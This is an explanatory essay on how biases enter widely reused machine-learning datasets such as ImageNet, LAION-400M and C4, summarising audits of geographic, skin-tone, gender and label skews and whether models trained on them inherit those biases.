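# Biases in widely used machine-learning datasets and what happens when the datasets are reused

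## What counts as a bias in a dataset, and how does it get there?

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples that researchers use to teach a computer program a task or to test how well it does that task. The examples may be photographs, sentences, recordings of speech or rows in a table of loan applicants. Large datasets take a lot of money and labour to make, so researchers and companies often reuse existing ones, even those made for another purpose. Some of these datasets contain very few photographs from Africa, very few faces of dark-skinned women, or labels that reflect where the police patrol more than who commits crimes. When thousands of people reuse a dataset, such faults could spread to systems its makers never had in mind.

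### How a program learns from a dataset

An image classifier is a program that receives a photograph and returns a word such as "bus" or "bridegroom". The problem it has to solve is its task. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) points out that one can define a task either by describing the desired relation between input and output ("name the main object in the picture") or by pointing to the pairs of pictures and words in a dataset. A mismatch between the two definitions causes a good deal of trouble, because the program learns only from the pairs while its developers have the description in mind.

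To build a program that recognises buses, developers collect photographs already tagged with the right word (the label) instead of writing rules. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program, now called a model, until its answers match the labels as often as possible. These photographs are the training data. The developers hold back others, the test data, to check how well the model does on new pictures. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of 1,000 loan records, with 600 used for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model, and 300 for the final test. Because all 1,000 come from the same place, anyone missing from the whole collection is also missing from the test records, and the test score can't reveal the omission.

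A benchmark is a dataset together with a score that researchers use to compare models. The most famous one for pictures is ImageNet. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness (2021), its creators took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and typed them into image search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr. They then paid about 49,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to check whether each picture showed what the noun described. The version most people call "ImageNet" comes from a 2012 competition and has about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories.

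People often train a model on ImageNet first (pretraining), then continue training it on a smaller set of pictures for their own task (fine-tuning), such as telling species apart or writing captions. Hardly anyone needs a program that sorts pictures into exactly ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but much of what a model learns from them is useful for other pictures too, so fine-tuning needs fewer examples than training from scratch. People can also build on ImageNet without ever opening it, by downloading a model that others have pretrained.

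### Biased for what?

A dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the people, things or quantities that its users take it to stand for. The same dataset can therefore be biased for one use and not for another. Street photographs from the United States may work well for a system that will run there but be a poor guide to traffic in Lagos. Suresh and Guttag similarly note that data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that data from Boston thirty years ago may not represent the city today.

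*Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tokas and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case close to the Lagos example. The study tested six models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries, on 10,547 photographs from six continents. The models did about equally well everywhere on people and cars, but they did worst in Africa and Asia on buses, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles and riders. They often found an object but gave it the wrong name, labelling African minibuses as cars and motorcycles with thin wheels as bicycles. The differences between continents shrank when the researchers merged car, bus and truck into one category, two-wheelers into another and people into a third, so that confusing look-alikes no longer counted as an error. Wrong names alone accounted for between 10% and 90% of the gap in outlining objects,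 depending on the case.

So Cityscapes is biased for someone who wants to count buses in Lagos, but it may be much less biased for someone who only needs to detect a large vehicle ahead.

The word "bias" has other meanings, which cause confusion. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) analysed the abstracts of 6,520 articles and found that some researchers use the word for a social and ethical problem, while others use it for a statistical quantity that engineers can adjust on purpose. Statisticians also speak of selection bias when the make-up of a sample differs from that of the population. Suresh and Guttag distinguish this from their own concern in an earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. Even if the training data match the population exactly,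 and pregnant women make up 5% of both, the model has few pregnant patients to learn from and will probably serve them worse. The dataset therefore falls short if a clinic takes it to represent each kind of patient it treats.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) adopts a narrower definition from international standards, under which data biases are properties of data that, if not addressed, make a system work better for some groups than for others. This definition covers most of the cases people worry about, but it leaves out those in which a misleading pattern makes the system wrong for everybody.

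Unfairness is different because it is a property of decisions. A loan model produces a score between 0 and 1, and a person at the bank decides how high the score must be for approval. Good data can't settle whether an applicant's fear of a wrongful refusal should count for more than a lender's fear of an unpaid debt. Decisions can also go wrong when the data are fine, for example when people use a tool for something it wasn't built to do. Suresh and Guttag mention tools built to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, which courts have used to help set the length of a sentence.

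### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag list seven sources of harm. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise while the data are being generated. The other four arise later: aggregation bias (using one model for groups that need different ones), learning bias (training choices that widen the gaps between groups), evaluation bias (a benchmark that does not represent the people the system will serve) and deployment bias (using the system for something other than its purpose). Evaluation bias is also a dataset problem, because a benchmark is a dataset.

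Suresh and Guttag distinguish these sources because they need different remedies, which they illustrate with two invented colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women, and the model improves. The other builds a model to predict from CVs who will make a good laboratory technician, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. His model gives women lower scores, and adding more women to the data doesn't change this.

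In their notation, *s* is the step that draws a sample from the population, and *t* is the step that turns what one wants to know (is this person qualified?) into something one can record (what rating did she get?). Adding records changes *s*, which is where the first colleague's problem was. The second colleague's problem was in *t*, and every new record relied on the same kind of prejudiced rating as the old ones.

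One can follow the making of a dataset from the beginning and find a way in for bias at each stage.

The first source of bias is the world the data describes. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. A collection of photographs that matched this figure would be accurate, and a search engine that drew on it would return almost only men for "CEO". Whether to call that a bias depends on whether one takes the pictures to represent the people who hold the job or the people who could. Barocas and colleagues prefer the word "stereotype" for an association that is true of the world but that they trace to prejudice, and keep "bias" for incorrect associations. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a difference between groups counts as historical bias only if one holds that in principle it should not exist, so anyone who considers the world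 as it stands legitimate will see no bias there.

Then somebody chooses where to get the data. ImageNet's creators wanted pictures of a wide range of things and collected them through search engines and Flickr. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

The choice of categories also introduces bias, which is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone has looked at a picture. Of the 1,000 categories in the 2012 ImageNet competition, 118 are breeds of dog and three are kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The organisers included so many breeds because computer-vision researchers at the time were interested in telling very similar things apart. But a model trained only on these categories cannot label someone as a nurse.

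Bias can also enter at the next stage, labelling. Each ImageNet picture has one label, taken from the search that found it. Workers on Mechanical Turk only confirmed that a picture returned by a search for, say, "chair" had a chair in it. Paullada and colleagues point out that when a picture shows several things, the label may name an object in the background, and a model that names the obvious one is marked wrong. They also report that when another team rebuilt ImageNet by the original procedure, the new version differed from the original, largely because of how many workers had to agree before a label counted.

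Finally, bias can enter when someone cleans the data. TIMIT, a collection of American speech from the late 1980s and one of the oldest benchmarks in the field, contains 630 speakers. Its makers also recorded a small number of people with foreign accents or with unusual speech or hearing, but left them off the CD-ROM. This probably seemed like tidying, but it meant that a speech recogniser could do well on TIMIT without being able to understand people with foreign accents.

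All these choices leave detectable patterns in a dataset, even one built to be varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a neural network trained to identify which of three large image datasets a picture came from was right 84.7% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing.

### Three kinds of bias

The stages describe how a bias gets into a dataset, but sorting biases by what is wrong with the data is more useful for judging how they will affect a new use.

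Representation bias means that some groups, places or situations are too rare in the data for the intended use, or appear there in a skewed way. The missing minibuses are an example.

Label bias means that the recorded label is systematically wrong, or that it measures a poor proxy for what the user wants to know. If tired workers mislabel one picture in twenty at random, the errors are noise, which tends to average out with enough pictures. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label and the ideal one that differs from group to group. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) takes its main example from the courts, which want to know who will reoffend but have records of who was arrested again. In a heavily policed neighbourhood the same behaviour leads to more arrests, so a model that predicts arrests very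 well will overstate the danger from the people who live there.

Ceccon and colleagues found that false labels could lead to far more discrimination than missing records, especially where other information in the data revealed who belonged to the disadvantaged group. They altered the training data in seven datasets, five of them tables and two of them medical images. In some runs they deleted records of the disadvantaged group, up to all of them. In others they changed a share of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged so that they could see the effects clearly. Deleting records led to less discrimination than the literature would suggest.

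A plausible reason is that a model can learn about borrowers under 25 from other borrowers if both groups repay their loans for much the same reasons, whereas nothing in the data corrects a false label. By the same reasoning, we should not expect the result to hold where the missing cases are different, as an African minibus is from a German bus.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but may not predict it elsewhere. The standard illustration is an old and probably untrue story about a program that seemed to tell Russian tanks from American ones but was relying on the weather, because all the Russian tanks had been photographed under cloud and all the American ones in sunshine. Paullada and colleagues cite a real case, in which models detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from marks that identify the hospital. Those marks would not help the models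 at a hospital that uses different ones.

Statisticians use the term more strictly. They call a correlation spurious if two things go together by coincidence or because of some third thing, as the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) explains. But not every such correlation is a danger to a program that only has to predict. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. That link will still be there next year, so a program could use it to predict one from the other. Correlations cause trouble for machine learning when they break in data from somewhere else.

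The three kinds overlap. If nearly all the photographs in a training set come from Europe and North America, and so nearly all the bridegrooms are wearing dark suits, the dataset has representation bias. It also has a spurious correlation between dark suits and the word "bridegroom", and a classifier that relies on the suit will do badly on photographs of a wedding in Lahore.

### The warning about reuse

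Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), who studied how datasets circulate, wrote in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that systematic biases are so common in the most prominent datasets that adopting these instead of carefully curating new ones "risks further entrenching existing biases".

Reuse spreads bias widely only if the prominent datasets are biased, many people reuse them, and the bias carries over to the new task. Koch and colleagues measured the reuse, but they relied on other people's audits for the biases and did not test whether a bias survives reuse. They were cautious about this, writing that adopting an established dataset for a new problem "isn't inherently a problem".

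Barocas and colleagues think that imbalances and stereotypes in a dataset sometimes, but not always, pass to the systems people build from it, and that it is hard to predict when they will. This probably depends largely on whether the new user trains on the old data, fine-tunes a model that somebody else pretrained on it, or uses it only as a test.

If bias is relative to use, reuse can also create a bias. Having three categories of people and 118 of dogs is not a serious fault in a dataset for a contest about telling similar things apart, but it becomes one when somebody uses the same pictures as the starting point for a program that has to recognise people.

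## Which biases have been found in widely used image datasets?

Auditing a dataset means counting what is in it and comparing the result with what its users assume it represents. This is hard for image datasets because they rarely record where a picture was taken or who is in it. Auditors have had to infer this from captions, web addresses and faces, and their methods affect how reliable their numbers are.

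### Where the photographs come from

The country shares for ImageNet given earlier come from *No Classification without Representation* (2017), by Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google. The paper also examined Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs released in 2016. The researchers inferred a photograph's country from the text around it and from information attached to its web address. They could do this for about 2 million of the Open Images photographs and for a smaller share of ImageNet. More than 32% of the located photographs in Open Images came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%.

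The photographs whose country could be identified may not be typical of the rest. But for India's share of all the photographs to match its share of the world's population, more than a fifth of the rest would have to be from India, which seems unlikely.

The team then tested whether the skew affected image classifiers. They took two existing classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and one on Open Images, and asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures that matched the datasets' labels and came from a community they identified with. Some labels were difficult to match because there are few Indian pictures of, for example, a baseball infielder or Captain America. Pictures of bridegrooms were easy to find, and both classifiers assigned the correct label a much lower probability for these than for the standard test pictures. The classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these bridegrooms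 as chain mail.

Using a second set of pictures, from 15 countries, the team found that the Open Images classifier gave American bridegrooms consistently high scores, while its scores for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. Scores for other categories differed little between countries.

When the researchers traced which parts of the misclassified pictures the ImageNet model had relied on most, it was the face in every case they looked at. Clothing is the more obvious explanation, and it may still have played a part, since the tracing methods are rough. But the result suggests that guesses about which pattern a model has picked up can be wrong.

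The test probably understates the problem. The people in Hyderabad used web search, and the team filtered the pictures from the 15 countries with a classifier. Both tools rely at least partly on image recognition, so a picture that no program could recognise as a bridegroom was unlikely to get into the test.

Shankar and colleagues thought the trouble might come from later adoption of the datasets for purposes other than those they were built for, and they didn't blame the makers. Koch and colleagues took up this concern four years later.

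### Objects in rich and poor homes

Country is a crude measure, since a wealthy household in Nairobi may own much the same things as one in London. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used photographs that came with each family's income. They were from Dollar Street, which sent photographers into 264 homes in 54 countries to record everyday things such as soap, spices and toothbrushes. The researchers, at Facebook, kept 117 kinds of object and dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item".

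The six systems tested were the commercial services of Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM as they stood in February 2019, and a research model trained on Tencent ML Images, a large public dataset. Each system gave its top five predictions for a photograph, and human judges decided whether any of them matched the photograph's label.

All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500. It was also about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. Microsoft's service labelled soap in a Nepalese home "food", "cheese", "bread", "cake" and "sandwich". The systems did not do well on soap in a British home either, but most of their labels were related to bathrooms.

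DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. First, they mapped the Flickr photographs in ImageNet, Open Images and COCO (another popular collection of everyday scenes) and found few from Africa, India, China or South-East Asia. Second, the makers of such datasets usually started from a list of English words, and a search in English misses pictures tagged in other languages. When the team searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and in Hindi, they got visibly different pictures. So a dataset's wedding pictures can be unrepresentative even if its makers search the whole world in English.

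Both causes are plausible, but the study didn't retrain any programs to test them, and the researchers had no access to the five companies' training data. The labels may also account for part of the gap. Dollar Street sometimes labels objects by their use, so "refrigerators" can mean pots and pans that a family uses to cool things. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), which relabelled the collection, gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A program that answers "straw mat" has identified the object correctly but could still be marked wrong. Such mismatches are likely to be more common in poor homes, so the test has some label bias, though nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap it explains.

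### Skin colour and gender in face datasets

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two benchmarks for face-analysis programs. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, contained 500 public figures and was meant to be geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, contained 2,284 people and was used to test programs that guess age and gender.

"Gender Shades" (2018) examined two face datasets, IJB-A and Adience, by labelling one photograph of each person by skin type. It avoided race because racial categories differ from country to country and each covers many shades of skin. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and counted the first three as lighter and the last three as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, while darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

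When a benchmark includes so few darker-skinned women, even a serious failure to classify them barely affects the score. A program that got a third of the darker-skinned women in IJB-A wrong would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. In April and May 2017 they used it to test three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The table shows the share of each group that the programs got wrong.

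| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Skin colour alone doesn't explain the pattern. Face++, a Chinese company's product, was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Reporting results only by gender or only by skin type would have hidden the highest error rates in averages.

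The pattern held when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately. They did this because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, which could have caused the errors. The South African portraits were sharp and consistent, and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other mistakes. The researchers add that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data.

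The study showed that two public benchmarks had few darker-skinned women and that three products performed badly on images of these women. It is reasonable to suspect that the products were trained on similarly skewed collections, but the study could not show this because nobody outside the companies knew what was in the training data.

These numbers describe products from the spring of 2017 and may not apply to current ones. Several face datasets from that period have also been withdrawn. IBM responded to the criticism with Diversity in Faces, a dataset of almost a million Flickr photographs balanced by age, gender and skin tone, which also included skull measurements. Crawford and Paglen (September 2019), in the essay *Excavating AI*, objected to the skull measurements, which reminded them of nineteenth-century race science, and to the use of people's photographs without their knowledge.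 By July 2020 the dataset was no longer available (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020, *Large image datasets*). Microsoft had withdrawn MS-Celeb, which contained about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, in June 2019, but many users had already downloaded it. Most of the complaints behind these withdrawals were about privacy and consent, which balancing a dataset does not address.

### Insults as labels

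The competition version of ImageNet has only three categories of people, but Crawford and Paglen counted 2,833 under "person" among the full collection's 21,841 categories. These came from WordNet, which, like any large dictionary, contains insults and slurs. They included "bad person", "loser", "kleptomaniac" and many terms of racial and sexual abuse. A photograph of a child in sunglasses had the label "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

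This is an extreme form of label bias. Someone can correct an ordinary mistake, such as the word "car" on a picture of a bus, but a photograph can't show whether a young woman on a beach towel is a kleptomaniac. The mistakes also follow a pattern. For example, one woman smiling in a bikini was given several labels that mean a promiscuous woman.

To show what a program could learn from this, Crawford and Paglen trained one on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Anyone could upload a portrait and see how the program labeled it, and the labels were often offensive. The project effectively demonstrated that a model will return the labels it has learned. It is weaker evidence about the usual ways of reusing ImageNet, because many people worked only with the 1,000 competition categories, which don't include the insulting labels.

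Crawford and Paglen go further and conclude that deleting offensive words or balancing skin colours cannot repair such a dataset, because sorting people into categories by their appearance is a political act whatever the categories are called. ImageNet's team evidently thought repair was worth trying, and announced in September 2019 that it would remove about half of the 1.5 million pictures in the person categories (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step.

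I would not treat all the categories alike.

A photograph cannot show whether someone is a "stranger" or a "friend", because that depends on who is asking, whereas a scuba diver is usually recognisable from the equipment.

The repaired version, released in 2021, keeps 158 of the person categories. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found that only one of 65 pretrained models in a popular online library had used it. They also found skews in the repaired version that removing insults could not have fixed. Every picture under "rapper" shows a Black man, and every picture under "legal representative" shows a man in a business suit.

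Like ImageNet, 80 Million Tiny Images took its vocabulary from WordNet. It had about 79 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, filed under some 76,000 nouns. Prabhu and Birhane found racial and misogynistic slurs among the nouns, with pictures of people filed under them. As far as they knew, nobody had ever audited the dataset.

After the press reported researchers' findings about 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020, its creators withdrew the dataset. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their explanation, which was partly that the dataset was too large and its images too small for people to recognise their contents easily. Both problems existed when they released it, and researchers had used it for years, including as a source of smaller benchmarks.

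Prabhu and Birhane also found that Tencent ML Images, the dataset behind the sixth system in the Dollar Street test, still had at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had marked for removal. Readers can trace this bias from one dataset to the other without statistics, because the same odd words appear in both.

### Counting people by machine

Image datasets can contain millions of pictures, too many to check by eye, so auditors increasingly use software to count the people in them. The results can depend heavily on the software. In the competition version of ImageNet, the face-analysis software used in Prabhu and Birhane's 2020 audit found about 101,000 people, roughly 27% of whom appeared to be women. A 2019 audit by Dulhanty and Wong had put the share of women at about 42%. ImageNet's own team later combined a commercial face detector with human checks and found more than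 560,000 faces. The software in the 2020 audit had evidently missed most of them, and there is no reason to think it missed men and women equally.

These difficulties matter for the largest audit of this kind, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). LAION-400M lists the web addresses of 400 million pictures with their captions, which are mostly short descriptions that website authors attach to pictures. Its makers selected the pairs automatically from Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, and researchers use them to train programs that connect pictures with language. Some pictures become unavailable as websites change, but the team had a copy from September 2022 with about 91% of the pairs.

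To label the people in the pictures, the researchers first used a detection program that drew a box around each person it found, 277 million in all. They discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because below that size programs' gender labels no longer reliably matched people's. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures. Three AI models that can describe pictures then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. From the boxes where the models' labels matched, the researchers selected 100,000 to train a smaller, faster classifier, which labelled the rest. They built a second classifier in a similar way for seven categories of race or ethnicity, plus "unclear".

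The gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time on test pictures from the same selection. These were mostly pictures on which three models had already agreed, so they were probably easier than average. On two other datasets, the classifier matched human labels 95% and 90% of the time.

Race was much harder. Two people labelled a sample of 648 pictures, and their agreement was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The classifier agreed with them almost as well, at 0.638, but the annotators themselves were not very consistent. They often differed over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, for example. All these labels record how people look to others, not how they identify, and the gender labels have no category for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

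### Who is in LAION-400M, and in what company

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. The classifier labelled about 28% of the boxes as White, about four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half got no racial label. In tests, the classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than people of other races, so their true share may be higher than 28%.

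The team ran the same classifiers on CC12M, a web collection of 12 million pairs, and found a similar make-up, with somewhat more White people. The skew therefore seems to come more from the web, or from the usual way of collecting pictures from it, than from anything specific to LAION.

The geographic distribution here differs from ImageNet's. When Girrbach and colleagues counted country names in captions, China came first with 1.78 million pictures, then France, the United States and India, with 1.59 million. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), which counts places in the captions of five other collections, warns that this method shows which places people mention, not where the photographs came from. Someone in Ohio who posts a picture of their kitchen has little reason to write "United States" under it, while a tourist in Beijing may well write "China". The counts therefore don't establish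 that geographic balance has improved since 2017. They are also still far out of proportion to population, since France has more pictures than India with about a twentieth of the people.

*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) looks only at captions about 20 common things, such as houses and roads. It too finds that some countries are represented far more than others in recent web collections. It also finds that pictures from the better-represented countries are only moderately more varied, so adding pictures from a neglected country may not be enough if they show much the same thing.

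A dataset can also be biased in what it associates with different groups of people. Girrbach and colleagues found every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist", "suspect" and "fraud". They then compared each group's share of the people in those pictures with its share in the whole dataset. Men's share was 57% higher in the pictures with crime words. The share of people whom the classifier perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, and that of Black people was 51% higher. A 206% increase would take a group from 2% of the people in the dataset to about 6% of the people in the pictures with crime words. The shares of Latino, South-East Asian and South Asian people were between 13% and 20% higher, and those of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

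A person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than the criminal, and a few words on the list, such as "battery", also have harmless meanings. The figure for Middle Eastern people may also be partly circular. The team found training pictures for the race classifier by searching captions for words such as "Arab" and "Persian", and many such pictures show armed conflict. If the classifier learned to treat soldiers in the background as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, it would exaggerate the link between Middle Eastern people and violence. But an excess of 206% seems too large for this effect alone to explain, and a model trained on the pairs can still learn to associate a man with the word "terrorist" in the caption even if he is a bystander.

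The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Excluding neutral captions, 33% were negative for pictures of men, 21% for women and 40% for people perceived as Middle Eastern. But a hate-speech detection program gave high scores more often to captions for pictures of women, and much of what it flagged was sexual.

### Do the models learn it?

In the audits of 2017 to 2019, there was often no firm evidence connecting a badly performing product to a dataset. Girrbach and colleagues could connect models to datasets more firmly because they studied two kinds of model with known training data, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. CLIP converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a text that belong together get similar lists. Other researchers had trained several versions of it on LAION-400M. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from a written description.

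The test used more than 2,600 words for people, mostly roles and occupations such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, the team took the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and worked out the share that showed women. This was the bias in the data. For CLIP, they measured the bias in the model as

(average similarity of the word to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities.

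A positive number means the model places the word closer to women. Stable Diffusion was prompted about 100 times for each word, with requests such as "A picture of a sailor", to count how many of the people it drew were women.

The team then plotted the bias in the data against the bias in the model for each word and drew the best-fitting straight line. R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that such a line can predict from the other, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which pictures of men and women the team used, and 0.64 and 0.63 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. The claim that simple counts in the data predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in the models is based on these values.

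The 60 to 70% figure is an R-squared, which measures how well the data predict which words lean further towards women or men than others. It is not the share of the bias that the data cause, because R-squared would not change if a model shifted every word towards men by the same amount. Something like this does seem to happen. Words that appear about equally often with men and women in LAION-400M tend to lean male in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion still draws mainly men for many words that appear mostly with women in the data.

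The study also shows only a correlation, since nobody changed the data and retrained the model to see whether its bias changed. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same project, rather than on LAION-400M, yet the line fitted it about as well as it fitted CLIP. The counts may therefore reflect associations found across the English-language web, and another large web collection might have predicted the models' bias nearly as well. If so, switching from one web dataset to another might not avoid the bias.

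The line predicts less well in some of the cases where a prediction would be most useful. Almost all the crime words were more strongly associated with men, both in the data and in CLIP, but the strength of a word's association in the data was a poor predictor of its strength in CLIP. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who are not White. The audit therefore did not establish that the models had learned the strong association it found in the captions between Middle Eastern people and crime.

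Other researchers have compared models trained on different data, and Girrbach and colleagues summarise two of these studies. Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP models of equal size, some trained on LAION-400M and others on OpenAI's private collection of 400 million pairs. The LAION models had more gender bias and the OpenAI models more racial bias, which is good evidence that the choice of dataset affects a model's biases. Birhane and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on a version with 2 billion pairs. With the larger dataset, some large models were 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69% more likely to label Latino men as criminals, while some smaller models were less likely to apply these labels.

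## Which biases have been found in widely used text and speech datasets?

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. The correct word is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use as much text as they can collect. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION's makers took their pictures and captions.

Common Crawl is a small Californian non-profit that has been saving copies of web pages since 2008. Each of its monthly crawls covers 2 to 3 billion web addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). Common Crawl cites a finding that developers trained at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 on filtered versions of its archive. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that BigScience, a research collaboration that wanted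 to build a more open multilingual model, included a filtered version of the archive in its training data partly because leaving it out might have spoiled comparisons with older models.

### From web page to training text

The raw archive is full of menus, error messages, pornography and abuse, so developers usually filter it before training, using some mix of four steps. One program identifies the language of each page so that developers can, for example, keep only English. Simple rules and lists of banned words remove pages that look like rubbish or might be offensive. A quality classifier keeps the pages that most resemble text its developers consider good, such as Wikipedia. Another program deletes duplicates.

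The best-documented result of such filtering is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 crawl. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The English pages in that crawl contained about 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). Rules about features such as length and punctuation cut this to 198 billion, and a blocklist of banned words cut it to 156 billion. The blocklist removed only about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a banned word.

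Text can also be missing before any filter runs. Common Crawl says that its archive is not a representative sample of the web, and in an interview for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), its main engineer calls it a "very, very small" part of the whole. The crawler gives priority to websites that are close to many others in the network of links. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), who works for Common Crawl, simulated this with part of a crawl from early 2024. When only 10% of the pages could be included, choosing websites by their links roughly halved the number of top-level domains, such as .com or .ke, compared with choosing at random. The simulation could only use websites that the crawler had already reached, so it can't show how many the crawler never finds.

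Dodge and colleagues sampled 175,000 web addresses from C4 and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, 340 were hosted in India, six in Pakistan and three in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites rent space on foreign servers, so the real gap is probably smaller, but the Nigerian count would have to be too low by a very large factor for Nigeria to be well represented.

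The largest source of text in C4 was Google's patent website. Up to about a tenth of the patents were machine translations, some of them made from scanned paper, so models trained on C4 learn partly from text that contains translation and scanning errors.

Dodge and colleagues also counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention particular ethnic groups. In paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% in those containing "Arab". The gap was smaller in the New York Times articles in C4, and there was none in those from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model built on C4 showed a similar bias when asked which of two people, for example an Arab woman and a Jewish woman, was the bad driver. This is consistent with the model having learned the association from C4, but Dodge and colleagues say they haven't shown cause and effect, and the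 model was later trained on other data too.

### Pages that don't look English enough

An English-language web page from Seoul may contain Korean names, or the same text in English and Korean. Programs that identify languages can misclassify such a page as non-English.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested how often this happens. They used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, where people or organisations describe themselves, to work out the country, the topics and, for individuals, the occupation. They then ran one other page from each website through ten filters that developers of language models had used.

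Most of the language-identification programs gave their lowest scores disproportionately to pages from Asia. The largest reported gap was for CLD2, the program used to build a text collection called the Pile. Removing the roughly 5% of pages that CLD2 scored lowest removed East Asian pages at 2.4 times the rate of Northern European ones. East Asian websites are more often about industrial products, and product pages score badly everywhere, but Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. They found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its wealth.

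The real losses may be larger, because the test left out pages that had already failed a looser check for English.

### The banned words

C4's makers used a blocklist called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words" to delete every page that contained any word on it. The list's creators originally wrote it to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, which is a sensible use because a missing suggestion does little harm.

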